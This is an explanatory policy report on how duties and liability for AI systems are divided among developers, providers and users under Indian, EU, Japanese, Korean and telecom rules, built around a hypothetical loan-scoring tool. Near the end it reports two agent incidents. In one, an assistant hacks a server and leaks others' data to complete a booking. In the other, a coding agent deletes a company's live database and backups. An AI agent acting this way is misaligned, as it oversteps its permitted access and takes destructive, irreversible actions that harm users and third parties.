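Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary document from two government ministries, distinguishes AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. Firm A would be the developer, firm B the provider because it builds the model into a product, and the bank the business user. This is more precise than the Indian list of actors, which treats firms A and B both as developers. The Japanese "provider" is narrower than the EU's, which can be a company that trains a model, a company that builds a product on it, or a bank that has modified the product. A contract that mentions "the provider" without saying which framework it means could therefore put a duty on the wrong company.

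The Japanese ministries expect each company to inform the next one in the chain, and they expect business users to keep to the use the provider intended. These expectations are not enforceable, so their effect depends largely on whether companies write them into contracts. Individuals who use AI outside business, and people affected by its use, such as loan applicants, have no duties under this division.

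South Korea's Basic Act, which is already binding, divides AI businesses into those that develop AI and those that use it to offer products or services. Firm A is in the first group, and firm B arguably belongs to both because it develops its tool using firm A's model.

The bank, which uses AI to help decide who gets loans, is harder to classify. If lending counts as a service that uses AI, the bank must arrange the supervision, risk management and explanations that the Act requires for high-impact systems. If the bank is just firm B's customer, those duties could fall only on firm B, which never meets the applicant. The first reading fits the Act's purpose better, because the Act lists loan screening as a high-impact use, and lenders do the screening.

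### One answerable company in India's telecom draft

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) took a simpler approach in draft guidelines released on 30 October 2026. Financial Express' *TRAI proposes board-level AI oversight for telcos* quotes the text, under which a licensed telecom company would be "accountable for the outcome of all AI systems used by it", whether it built or bought them. This would matter because most AI in Indian telecom networks comes from suppliers, often inside radio equipment, spam filters or customer service chatbots, as Legal 500's *Board-Approved Algorithms* (2026) explains.

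TRAI would also require each company to have a board-approved AI policy, a governance committee under a senior executive, and an inventory of all its AI systems. A company could use only the systems in its inventory. It would have to rate each system as high, medium or low risk, assess it before deployment or modification, arrange human oversight, and report serious failures to TRAI.

Suppliers have no direct duties under the draft, but licensed companies would pass many of their own duties on to them. Before buying a system, the companies would have to investigate the supplier's credibility, the system's limitations and the quality of its training data. Suppliers would have to disclose AI embedded in their products, and contracts would have to cover audits, inspections, incidents and the allocation of risk.

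TRAI presents the draft as a way to implement the national Guidelines consistently in telecoms, and the draft uses the same seven sutras. But it makes a single company answerable to the regulator instead of grading responsibility, much as the Reserve Bank's committee did for lenders. The national committee's three criteria would matter only when the telecom company and its supplier later argued about who should bear the cost.

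TRAI's draft guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 27 November. They have no separate penalty regime, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's note *Accountability By Design* (2026). Legal 500 reports that TRAI's press release does not identify the legal basis for the guidelines, and that TRAI has yet to set deadlines for incident reports. Authorities would deal with violations of other laws under those laws, according to Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures to the regulator*.

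### Three faults in the loan tool

The payslip error is a fault in firm A's model. A fault could also lie in firm B's integration, for example if its code treats a blank employer field as "unemployed" and so lowers the scores of self-employed people. Or it could lie in the bank's use, for example if the bank runs the tool on farm loans although firm B states in the manual that it tested the tool only on salaried borrowers. The table shows who would owe what in each case if a financial regulator had adopted the telecom rule for banks and the EU's high-risk rules already applied.

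| Fault | India's Guidelines | EU AI Act | Japan and South Korea | Telecom rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's model drops a digit | Firm A for the model; firm B and the bank for checks they should have made | Firm B corrects the tool; firm A gives information and help; the bank monitors and reports | Japan expects firm A to test and inform; Korea requires risk management, at least from firm B | The bank answers, then turns to firm B |
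| Firm B's code misreads a blank field | Mainly firm B | Firm B corrects the tool; the bank monitors and reports | Firm B in both countries | The bank answers, then turns to firm B |
| Bank uses the tool on farm loans | Mainly the bank, if firm B warned it | The bank, which may also become a provider | Japan expects the bank to keep to the intended use; Korea depends on the bank's status | The bank |

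The blank field is the easiest case because firm B wrote the code, could have tested it and can fix it. The only real disagreement is whether the regulator deals with firm B directly or through the bank.

The payslip error is the hardest case under the Indian criteria. Firm A could argue that it sold a general model and did not expect it to be used for lending. Firm B could argue that it did not cause the error. The bank could argue that it relied on two specialist companies. All three arguments have some merit, and a regulator would need test records from each company to weigh them.

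The EU's answer is clearer because firm B is responsible for the tool's accuracy, even when a component it bought causes the problem. Firm B therefore has a strong reason to test each new version of the model before its customers receive it. It can do so only if firm A announces new versions and keeps the old one available for a while.

Under EU rules, the bank's role depends partly on whether using the tool for farm loans is a substantial modification. Schnurr considers a similar case, extending a hiring tool to all job roles, ambiguous. If the bank remains a deployer, it has still ignored the instructions. If it becomes a provider, it must also assess the tool as firm B once did, and firm B must help it.

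Under the telecom rule, the bank is responsible in all three cases. The regulator can order the bank to stop without first investigating the whole chain, and the applicant does not need to know that firms A and B exist. The disadvantage is that firm A, the only company that can repair the model, will not be contacted by anyone with power over it unless the contracts work.

### What has to pass along the chain

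Any of these schemes can fail if the answerable company does not know enough to act. Five kinds of information matter most.

| Information | Who sends it | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Firm A to firm B, firm B to the bank | What data the model learned from, and what a score of 62 means |
| Test results | Firm A to firm B, firm B to the bank | Error rates on payslips in each language |
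| Known limits | Firm A to firm B, firm B to the bank | Weak on Marathi, untested on farm incomes |
| Logs | The bank to firm B, and firm B to firm A if needed | The payslip, the figure the model extracted, and the model version |
| Incident notices | The bank to firm B to firm A, then back to every customer | The missing digit, and the versions that cause it |

Banks have to send logs and incident notices up the chain because one bank rarely has enough cases to see a pattern. If the missing digit affects one application in 500, a bank with 1,000 applications a month will see it about twice a month, and an officer may blame a bad scan. Forty such banks will see it about 80 times a month. If they all reported it, firm B could recognise the fault within weeks and tell firm A which version to examine.

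Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply fully with the Act. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in* (Bertuzzi, 2026), MLex reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. The final text now names AI models among the things suppliers provide, so it clearly covers firm A. Article 25 itself sets no penalty for a supplier that refuses.

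Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the EU AI Act defines the information suppliers must share only by reference to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The paper examines six requirements that a firm may need a supplier's help to meet: risk management, data governance, accuracy and security, record-keeping, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

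The Indian committee wants companies to share information mainly with regulators and the public. It recommends that they publish transparency reports, or share them confidentially with regulators if the reports contain proprietary information. The national incident database would inform policymakers. No recommendation specifically asks one company to tell another about a known weakness. The sixth sutra, which promises users explanations, comes closest, but only if "user" includes a company that buys a model.

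TRAI's draft would do more here, because it would require telecom companies to obtain this kind of information before buying and to secure audit rights by contract. TRAI could also use incident reports to issue advisories, according to Hindustan Times. An advisory to every company that uses the same equipment would reach customers the supplier had chosen not to tell.

### Where the information stops

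Companies in a supply chain usually obtain information through contracts, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The bank has a contract with firm B but not with firm A, and firm B may not have one with firm A either. Schnurr describes companies that access models through a cloud provider, which hosts models from many developers. Firm B's contract would then be with the cloud provider, which may know little about how firm A trained the model. The chain is longer still if firm B builds on a general assistant that another company built around the model, as Microsoft did with Copilot and OpenAI's models.

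CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that the AI Act barely addresses cloud and model platforms, although they could be central to monitoring risk and sharing information. A hosting company can see which customers use which version of a model, so it could notify them all of a fault within a day.

Even companies with a direct contract may refuse to share information. SCHUFA withheld the factors behind its scores as a trade secret, and Telangana would not release the code of its welfare software because the supplier had rights over it. Article 25 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets when a company helps a new provider. Legal 500 expects foreign suppliers to raise the same objection to TRAI's audit clauses, and notes limits on audit access to systems hosted outside India.

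To protect Marathi speakers, firm B needs an error rate for each language and a notice when the model changes, not firm A's training data. Firm A can supply both and still reasonably keep its methods secret. Logs are harder to share because they contain applicants' payslips, and the bank may have no legal basis for sending those to another company. The bank could remove names and account numbers, or let firm B's engineers inspect the cases on the bank's own systems.

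Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk markets such as medicine if they find the duty to share information uncertain or excessive. CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the paper's series and have an interest in light duties. The concern is still plausible for a small company that sells a component for a few hundred euros, but it is weaker for firm A, which can give the same test results to thousands of customers.

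Open-weight models make the problem worse. If firm A publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and run a copy. Firm A may not know which companies have done so, in which case it cannot warn them individually. It also cannot update or withdraw copies on other people's computers. However, firm B can test the model as thoroughly as it likes and keep a version that works, so it depends less on firm A's goodwill.

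The EU AI Act fits this situation awkwardly. Its duty to have a written agreement does not apply to suppliers that publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. Read literally, this means firm A would need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on its free model, including companies it has never heard of. But a different part of the Act exempts the makers of most open-source general-purpose models from preparing documentation for those same companies. A standard document published with the weights would be a practical compromise, and the AI Office could recommend one.

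Once firm B fine-tunes the model on loan files, firm A's documentation and test results no longer describe it accurately. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Firm B would use a tiny fraction of that. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible when a smaller change does not create a new model, so the documentation may go out of date with nobody obliged to correct it. This gap matters more when a company fine-tunes a model and passes it on to others for general use than it does for the loan tool, because firm B must still document and test the whole high-risk system.

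AI agents can add suppliers while they work. If the bank's agent looks up an employer through a search engine, the search company has supplied something that affects the decision, but it has no contract with firm B and does not know that its results feed a lending system. Schnurr doubts that a developer could get a written agreement in such cases, and notes that a free web service usually has no open-source licence and so may not qualify for the exemption. Firm B can reduce the problem by limiting the agent to sources with which it has agreements.

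Information can also fail to reach a company even when every company involved has behaved properly. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first supplier recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, making it more accurate. The second system now receives scores on a scale its developer never tested, and its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. The same could happen if a credit bureau recalibrated its scores and firm B's tool kept interpreting them in the old way. Neither recalibration would necessarily count as a substantial modification, so the bureau should notify the companies that use its scores even when it has only improved them.

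### The moral crumple zone

When companies cannot or will not trace a fault up the value chain, the last person involved in the decision tends to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system, even one with little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

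One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed the signal sent to the valve, not its position. Much of the blame still fell on the operators who misread the situation.

In a more recent case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her several seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

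Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of its drivers. The driver bore some of the blame, and operators who expect to be excused for everything have less reason to pay attention. Elish's argument is strongest as a claim about proportion, that the person with the least power over the design should not carry most of the responsibility for it.

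The loan officer is in a similar position. Suppose the bank uses the tool on farm loans, gives the officer 90 seconds per case and never passes on firm B's warning about salaried borrowers. If a farmer complains about a refusal, the file will show that the officer confirmed it, and the bank can blame one employee's poor judgement.

The Indian Guidelines could allow the officer to be assigned a large share of the responsibility, because they count end-users among those who may carry obligations and, on paper, the officer's function is to make the final decision. The due diligence criterion could increase that share, because firms A and B will have test reports to show and the officer will have a log of hurried decisions. A regulator could prevent this by judging a person's function by what they had the power, time and information to change.

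The draft rules from India's Supreme Court committee go further and make the person who uses AI solely responsible for the result. That is defensible for a judge, who can ignore the software and decide the case from the record, but much harder to defend for a court clerk who certifies transcripts from a system the court chose and told the clerk to use.

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer's duties fall on the bank, which must give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who lacked these could point to the bank's breach. The Act does not stop the bank from disciplining the officer anyway, so the officer's protection depends on employment law and on whether the officer kept evidence. Japan and Korea also assign duties to businesses rather than individual employees, which spares the officer those duties but does not protect the officer from the employer.

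TRAI's draft offers the best way to divide duties within a company. The board approves the policy, and a senior executive heads a committee that can have a system modified or withdrawn, so the people responsible have the power to act. If a regulator applied the same rule to banks, a bank's directors would have to explain why the bank was using the tool on farm loans.

The same rule can also create a crumple zone between companies. Large telecom companies can negotiate with their suppliers, and Jio says it built the AI platform in its network itself. A small cooperative bank that licenses firm B's tool on standard terms has no such leverage, yet it would answer to the regulator for a model it cannot inspect. TRAI expects contracts to solve this, but a supplier can refuse the clauses and sell to other customers. A regulator that wanted to extend the rule to small lenders would need to pair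 it with a direct duty on suppliers to disclose known faults, as the EU has begun to do in Article 25.

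## Liability, complaints and enforcement

Duties to test, document and monitor an AI system help a refused applicant only if somebody is held responsible for breaking them. Suppose the bank refused her a loan of 200,000 rupees at 14 per cent interest because firm A's model dropped a digit from her payslip, and she borrowed the money elsewhere at 30 per cent. She would pay about 32,000 rupees more in interest in the first year. She may want the bank to reopen her application, compensation for the extra interest, or a regulator to punish whoever caused the error. In India she would have to take these requests to different bodies, none of which was designed with AI lending in mind.

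### Where the applicant can complain

A loan applicant refused by a bank that uses AI would first complain to the bank. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for organisations that deploy AI to set up complaints channels that are easy to find and available in several languages and formats, and to reply within a reasonable time. They also say people should be able to report harm without fear of retaliation. They do not specify how many days are reasonable, whether the bank must give reasons, or who hears the applicant if the bank refuses her again. Their chart of institutions includes one specialised appeals body, the Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears appeals from users of online platforms, not from borrowers.

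Outside the bank she has four main options.

| Where | Against whom | What she must show | What she could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank's ombudsman | The bank | A failure in the bank's service | Correction or compensation |
| Consumer commission | The bank, perhaps firm B | That she is a consumer and the service was deficient | Compensation |
| Data Protection Board | The bank | That the bank used inaccurate data to decide about her | A fine, which goes to the government |
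| Civil court | Any of the three companies | Duty, breach, causation and loss | Damages |

The Reserve Bank's 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded complaints about a lender's commercial decisions, and a bank would probably call any refusal to lend a commercial decision. An applicant refused a loan because her payslip was misread would have to argue that the misreading was a clerical failure. To use a consumer commission, she would normally need to have paid or promised to pay for the service, and it is unclear whether a processing fee would be enough.

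The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 also allows claims over defective products. Mondaq's legal commentary *Commercial AI Deployments* predicts that courts will treat AI sold as an autonomous decision-making tool as a product, whose maker is liable regardless of fault, and AI sold as an assistant as a service. This gives Firm B another reason to call its tool an assistant. AI companies are also hard to classify as manufacturers, sellers or service providers under the Act. An Indian Institute of Technology Madras paper, reported by ThePrint, found that a model developer might count as a manufacturer, while a company that fine-tunes a model could be either a seller or a service provider. Settling this would do little for the loan applicant, because the Act's definition of harm in product claims excludes purely economic loss, but it would matter more to a patient injured by a diagnostic tool.

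The Digital Personal Data Protection Act fits the payslip error best. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate if they are likely to use it in a decision about the person. But the rules issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare, and the Act provides for penalties but not compensation. It also repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act. *India's AI Governance Regime*, a law firm's guide (Krishnamurthy, 2026), lists that section as a source of compensation for negligent handling of sensitive data.

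A negligence claim could reach firms A and B as well as the bank. *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms*, a note from another law firm, King Stubb & Kasiva, stresses that the result depends on each party's role and degree of control. The applicant must first prove that the company she is suing owed her a duty of care. This is difficult with firm A, which has never heard of her and may not know that lenders use its model. She must then prove causation. If the bank approves 40 per cent of applicants like her when it reads their payslips correctly, her claim would fail because she probably would not have got the loan anyway. If the fault led to 100 such refusals, it would have cost about 40 people their loans, but none of them could prove it.

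The evidence may also be gone by the time someone complains. Rules from CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, require companies to keep system logs for 180 days, and the Indian committee considers this requirement applicable to AI in financial technology. An applicant who learns after eight months that software misread her payslip may find that the bank has lawfully deleted the record.

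People harmed by the state have a stronger legal claim than people harmed by private companies. According to Krishnamurthy, the constitution requires public bodies using AI to avoid arbitrary decisions, treat people equally and follow due process, while private companies face such requirements only indirectly, through consumer and anti-discrimination law. Families in Telangana could therefore ask a High Court to restore their food cards. An applicant refused a loan by a state-owned bank might be able to make a similar argument, although judges rarely tell banks whom to lend to. The committee's annex, which matches AI harms to existing laws, covers discrimination in hiring but has no entry for lending.

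### Graded liability, worked through

The committee proposes a graded system in which a company's responsibility is proportional to its function, the risk it anticipated and the care it took. Read literally, this would make careful companies more responsible, which cannot be the intention. This example assumes instead that care reduces responsibility, and that a court has to divide the applicant's 32,000 rupees.

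Suppose the court attributes 40 per cent of the harm to firm A because of its function, and 30 per cent each to firm B and the bank. Firm A tested its new version in most languages but not in Marathi, so the court halves its responsibility. Firm B tested nothing and gets no reduction. The bank audited the tool and trained its officers, so its responsibility falls by 80 per cent. The committee has not specified what happens to the part of the loss that these reductions remove.

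| Rule | Firm A pays | Firm B pays | Bank pays | Applicant bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care reduces what a company owes | 6,400 | 9,600 | 1,920 | 14,080 |
| Care moves the loss onto less careful companies | 11,430 | 17,140 | 3,430 | 0 |
| Bank pays everything, then recovers from the others | 11,430 | 17,140 | 3,430 | 0, even if firm B is bankrupt |

The first rule is closest to the committee's wording, and under it the applicant recovers less the more careful the companies were. If all three had taken every reasonable precaution, she would receive nothing. The committee notes that AI systems can cause harm "despite reasonable precautions" but does not address who should then bear the loss.

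Companies can fairly object to paying for errors that no reasonable test would have found, and a small firm might stay out of lending if it had to pay for them. But the applicant could not have taken any precautions, and the companies can spread the cost. If the fault affects one application in 500 and costs each victim 32,000 rupees, the companies could cover it for 64 rupees per application. These points favour the second or third rule for compensation, and the third also spares the applicant from suing companies she cannot identify.

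The committee's risk criterion does not help to divide the loss in this example, because all three companies contributed to the same loan refusal and the level of risk is the same for each. It makes more sense to use risk to decide how strict the liability rule should be. A court could hold companies liable for high-risk uses even if they were careful, and for a film recommender only if they were careless. The committee does not propose this or any other way of combining the criteria, and it does not say who would assign the percentages or who must prove that a company was careful.

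*Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), a report by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, recommends basing liability on control instead. This would remove two of the committee's criteria and the conflicts between them. Most of the loss would then fall on firm A, because only firm A can retrain its model. But the applicant would have to find out who controlled what, so the approach would work for her only if the companies had to disclose their records.

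### Tolerance for first errors

Liability can mean compensating a victim or facing a regulator's penalty. The national committee uses the word for both, but the RBI committee on AI in finance separated them. Under the RBI committee's approach, a lender must always compensate customers in full for losses that its AI causes. Only the supervisory response is graded, and the Reserve Bank would respond more gently to a lender's first failure.

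The RBI committee proposes that supervisors give a lender a chance to fix a problem before starting full enforcement, provided the lender already has safeguards such as incident reporting, analysis of what caused a failure, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The lender loses this leniency if it repeats the breach, was grossly negligent or fails to correct a fault it knows about. The committee argues that if regulators punish every mistake, developers will restrict their systems so heavily that the systems lose much of their value.

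Tolerating first errors is reasonable for penalties, particularly because a lender that fears punishment may hide its failures. But the national committee cites the tolerance for "first time/one-off aberrations" and leaves out the duty to compensate. It adds that the rule of law is paramount and that enforcement should focus on preventing harm while leaving space for responsible innovation. A reader of only the national text could conclude that a company should neither be penalised for its first error nor have to compensate anyone for it.

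Neither committee explains how to count errors, which is harder with software than with people. If the payslip fault affects one application in 500, a bank with 1,000 applications a month will wrongly process about 24 in a year. A regulator could count those as 24 breaches or as one. Forty such banks using the same tool would make about 960 errors a year, and each could truthfully tell the regulator that this was its first failure. A regulator could avoid this by treating the fault as a single event across the industry and ending the tolerance for every bank once one of them has reported it and the others have had time to act.

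The RBI committee also wants lenders that serve excluded borrowers to innovate "without fear of regulatory/supervisory action". Together with the lighter requirements it suggests for small loans, this would leave compensation as the main protection for first-time borrowers, who are probably the least likely to know they can claim it.

### Voluntary pressure on companies

Because voluntary commitments carry no penalty, the national committee lists six other ways to put pressure on companies. Companies could publish transparency reports with test results and impact assessments, have auditors or standards bodies validate their systems (the committee calls this self-certification), and write their commitments into their terms of service. Regulators and parliamentary committees could question companies in hearings. Competitors and civil society could watch for violations and report them. Developers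 could build compliance into the software itself.

Of these mechanisms, peer monitoring would achieve the least in the loan example, because no competitor or campaigner sees the bank's refusals. It works better for public products such as chatbots, which anyone can test. A transparency report could help if firm A had to publish error rates by language, but a company that writes its own report can choose which results to include. Changing the terms of service may be the strongest of the written commitments, because customers can enforce a promise in a contract.

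Building compliance into the software would probably have prevented the harm. Firm B could program the tool to hold any refusal where the income on the payslip differs sharply from the deposits in the applicant's account. Once in place, this check works without any threat of punishment, but somebody has to think of it first, and firm B has little reason to pay for it unless it expects to bear some of the cost of errors.

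The committee would also reward companies that adopt voluntary safeguards, with public certification, technical help, venture capital and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision. It recommends "reasonable legal immunities" for sandbox tests if companies publish what they tested, the safeguards they used and the risks they found. The committee does not say whether the immunity covers claims from people harmed in a test. It should not cover them, because members of the public have not agreed to bear the harm from an experiment. The RBI committee did not extend its tolerance to compensation for the same reason.

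The committee suggested that the IT ministry publish a schedule for compliance with these mechanisms within 9 to 12 months, a period that ended in November 2026. By then the ministry was working on a consultation paper for binding rules.

### Safe harbour and generative AI

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act is the existing Indian rule that comes closest to settling liability for an AI company. It gives intermediaries a safe harbour, or conditional immunity, for unlawful third-party content. For example, a phone company is not liable for a threat that one customer sends to another. According to the committee's summary, an intermediary is immune if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it, and if it observes the due diligence that the government's rules require.

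Generative AI fits these conditions badly. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a shopkeeper, and it wrongly answers that he has a conviction for fraud. If a search engine had linked to a newspaper article with the same claim, the newspaper would be the author, but no third party wrote the chatbot's sentence. The model composed it, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against modifying content, though a developer might argue that the user started the exchange and that the model drew on other people's writing. The committee concluded that the immunity appears not to cover many systems that generate or modify content. A chatbot that quotes and links to web pages is a harder case, because part of its answer is someone else's.

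In July 2026 a member of parliament asked whether generative AI services count as intermediaries, and whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from those that create their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, replied in writing on 29 July. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, he said that both a service's status as an intermediary and its immunity depend on "the nature of the service provided", its functions and the applicable law. He did not specify which functions count, so courts must decide case by case.

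Other official statements are mixed. An official quoted in Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* said AI companies are currently generally understood to fall under the broad category of intermediaries, but rejected as unfair the argument that a company is not responsible for content because it only provides the tool. Amendments to the government's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require intermediaries to use technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful synthetic content. Intermediaries must also label lawful AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata. The duty to stop users from creating content makes sense only if some companies that offer generation tools are intermediaries.

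An intermediary that breaks these rules loses its immunity, but a company that labels everything correctly could still be liable if the unlawful content is its own. Because of the uncertainty, a start-up cannot tell whether it needs insurance against its chatbot's statements, and the shopkeeper cannot tell whether suing the developer is worth the expense.

Section 79 would do little to protect firm B or the bank, because the credit score is their own output and the applicant's complaint is about being denied a loan, not about unlawful content. The committee wants the government to amend the Act to clarify liability, but if the amendment covers only chatbots and platforms, people harmed by automated decisions will be no better off.

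### What the EU kept and what it dropped

The European Commission proposed two directives in September 2022 to make claims over AI easier. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

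The other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas presents these presumptions and disclosure rights as a response to companies holding most of the information.

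The directive settles several questions that the Indian committee left open. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which resembles the third rule in the table above. Firm B would be liable as manufacturer, and firm A could be too if its model was the defective component. The bank would be liable only if it had substantially modified the tool.

The loan applicant could not use the directive, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, but not higher interest payments. The withdrawn proposal would have helped her more, since it covered any kind of loss that national law recognises. But its preamble excluded harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account. The bank would have argued that the loan officer made the decision, and the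 dispute would have been about whether the tool had advised the officer or made the decision itself.

An applicant in the EU is still in a better position than one in India, because the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for harm caused by a breach and the Indian data protection law does not. If the bank broke the regulation's rules on automated decisions, she could claim her extra interest, but she would need to prove that the breach caused it.

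| | India | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a faulty AI product | Product claim possible, but the companies' categories are unclear | No need to prove carelessness, and courts can presume technical facts |
| Lost money from a wrongful AI decision | Consumer or negligence claim | Data protection or national negligence claim |
| Help in obtaining the company's evidence | Ordinary court procedure | Disclosure orders in product claims |
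| Compensation for misuse of personal data | None under the new data protection law | Yes |

### When an AI agent causes the harm

AI agents often work through other companies' systems, so more parties may share the blame for a mistake, but the agent itself cannot be one of them. In 2022 a traveller, Jake Moffatt, asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers and received a wrong answer. When the airline refused the discount, he took it to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts.

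That case was simple because one company ran the chatbot and dealt with the customer. The column also describes an assistant whose user asked it to book a class at midnight. The server holding her data was down for maintenance, so the agent hacked into it and leaked other people's information. The victims had no relationship with the user, the agent's developer or the company behind the model. Singapore's IMDA convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community to study such cases, and their discussion paper covers how strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, might work. In India, *Governing AI Agents*, from IIT Madras's responsible AI centre, CeRAI, lists liability first among five unresolved issues and finds no settled way to allocate it among the companies behind an agent. CeRAI's head, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the Guidelines committee.

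On 30 October 2026 the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body that the software association Nasscom set up, published a liability guide for companies that use AI agents. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a discussion paper that the council will update, and reports that it applies existing legal doctrines instead of proposing new standards.

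*Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide* (Das, 2026) reports that the council's main idea is that liability depends on who hosts and controls the agent. If the bank rents an agent that firm B hosts, the two share responsibility with the other suppliers. If the bank runs a model on its own servers and designs the agent's decisions itself, it would probably become the main legal owner of both the infrastructure and the agent's behaviour. The council warns that such control will "eliminate your external liability shield" and calls this a paradox, presumably because companies often host AI themselves to reduce other risks, such as leaks of customer data.

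The principle is sensible because the company that designs an agent can best prevent its errors, but it could also encourage a bank to give up control. A bank that rents firm B's agent shares liability with the firm, but is less able to see the agent's records or correct its faults, which leaves the applicant worse off. Regulators could remove this incentive by making the bank fully answerable to the applicant whether it runs the agent itself or rents it, and using hosting and control only to divide the cost among the companies.

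The council also rejects choosing between the organisation that uses AI and its suppliers when assigning liability. It considers such a choice legally flawed and "commercially paralysing". That objection is fair when applied to the final division of costs, but weaker when applied to whom the victim can approach first, because a company that answers to the public can still recover money from the rest. The council represents an industry with many suppliers, who have an interest in blurring this distinction.

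Its most practical warning is about AI that enters a company unnoticed, through browsers, office assistants or updates to existing software. If a loan officer uses a browser assistant to summarise an applicant's file, the bank may be responsible for the summary without knowing that the assistant exists.

In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. The agent came from Cursor and ran on a model from another company, Anthropic. Under the council's approach, a lawyer would still have to ask who hosted each part, who allowed the agent to reach the backups, and who could have required approval before a deletion. PocketOS may have controlled some of this, but any customers who lost data would have had no control over it.

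### From no separate law to a planned one

In November 2025 the Indian committee considered a separate AI law unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks", but officials began to reconsider within a year. In April 2026 the government formed a group of ten under the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, to oversee AI policy. In June he said that the existing IT law predates the rise of AI and that India might need a new framework. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (July 2026), S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that existing provisions were adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that an additional law might be needed.

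Business Standard linked the discussions partly to new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find weaknesses in old banking software. Vaishnaw announced a consultation paper on 8 October at the launch of a World Bank report that advised countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws. Krishnan said at the event that the report's advice resembled India's earlier policy, but that the risks had since become much clearer, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*.

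A new statute is still uncertain. On 23 October, Vaishnaw did not specify whether the consultation would lead to a separate law, amendments or some other framework, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works?* (2026). "We can't have a law which is at standstill," an official told Hindustan Times in early December, explaining why the paper was late.

That remark is the main argument for leaving the details to sector regulators, who can revise their rules much faster than Parliament can amend an act. They also know their industries. Another official told Hindustan Times that strict rules from the ministry would affect every sector, while a financial or telecom regulator can be strict only where the risk is high. The Reserve Bank and the securities regulator had already begun this work, so lenders would not have to wait for a statute.

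However, sector rules leave gaps. A recruitment website or a landlord may have no regulator that supervises its use of AI, and a state welfare department does not answer to the Reserve Bank. Suppliers such as firm A sell to every sector without belonging to any, so three regulators could each demand different documents from them without having direct power over them. Most importantly for the applicant, a regulator can order a bank to compensate its customers, but usually only Parliament could change what she must prove in court against firm A or firm B.

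The ministry's current plan, with general principles in a central document and details in sector rules, could combine the advantages of both, depending on what the ministry counts as a principle. If the central text only repeats the seven sutras, the applicant will still have the same four imperfect routes. A short act could define the developer, the deployer and the affected person, let courts order companies to disclose their records, and make the deployer pay the victim before the companies dispute their shares of the liability. It could also bind government departments. Business Standard reports that the two advisory bodies working on the law have suggested starting with finance and public services. That would at least cover both the refused borrower and the family that lost its food card.

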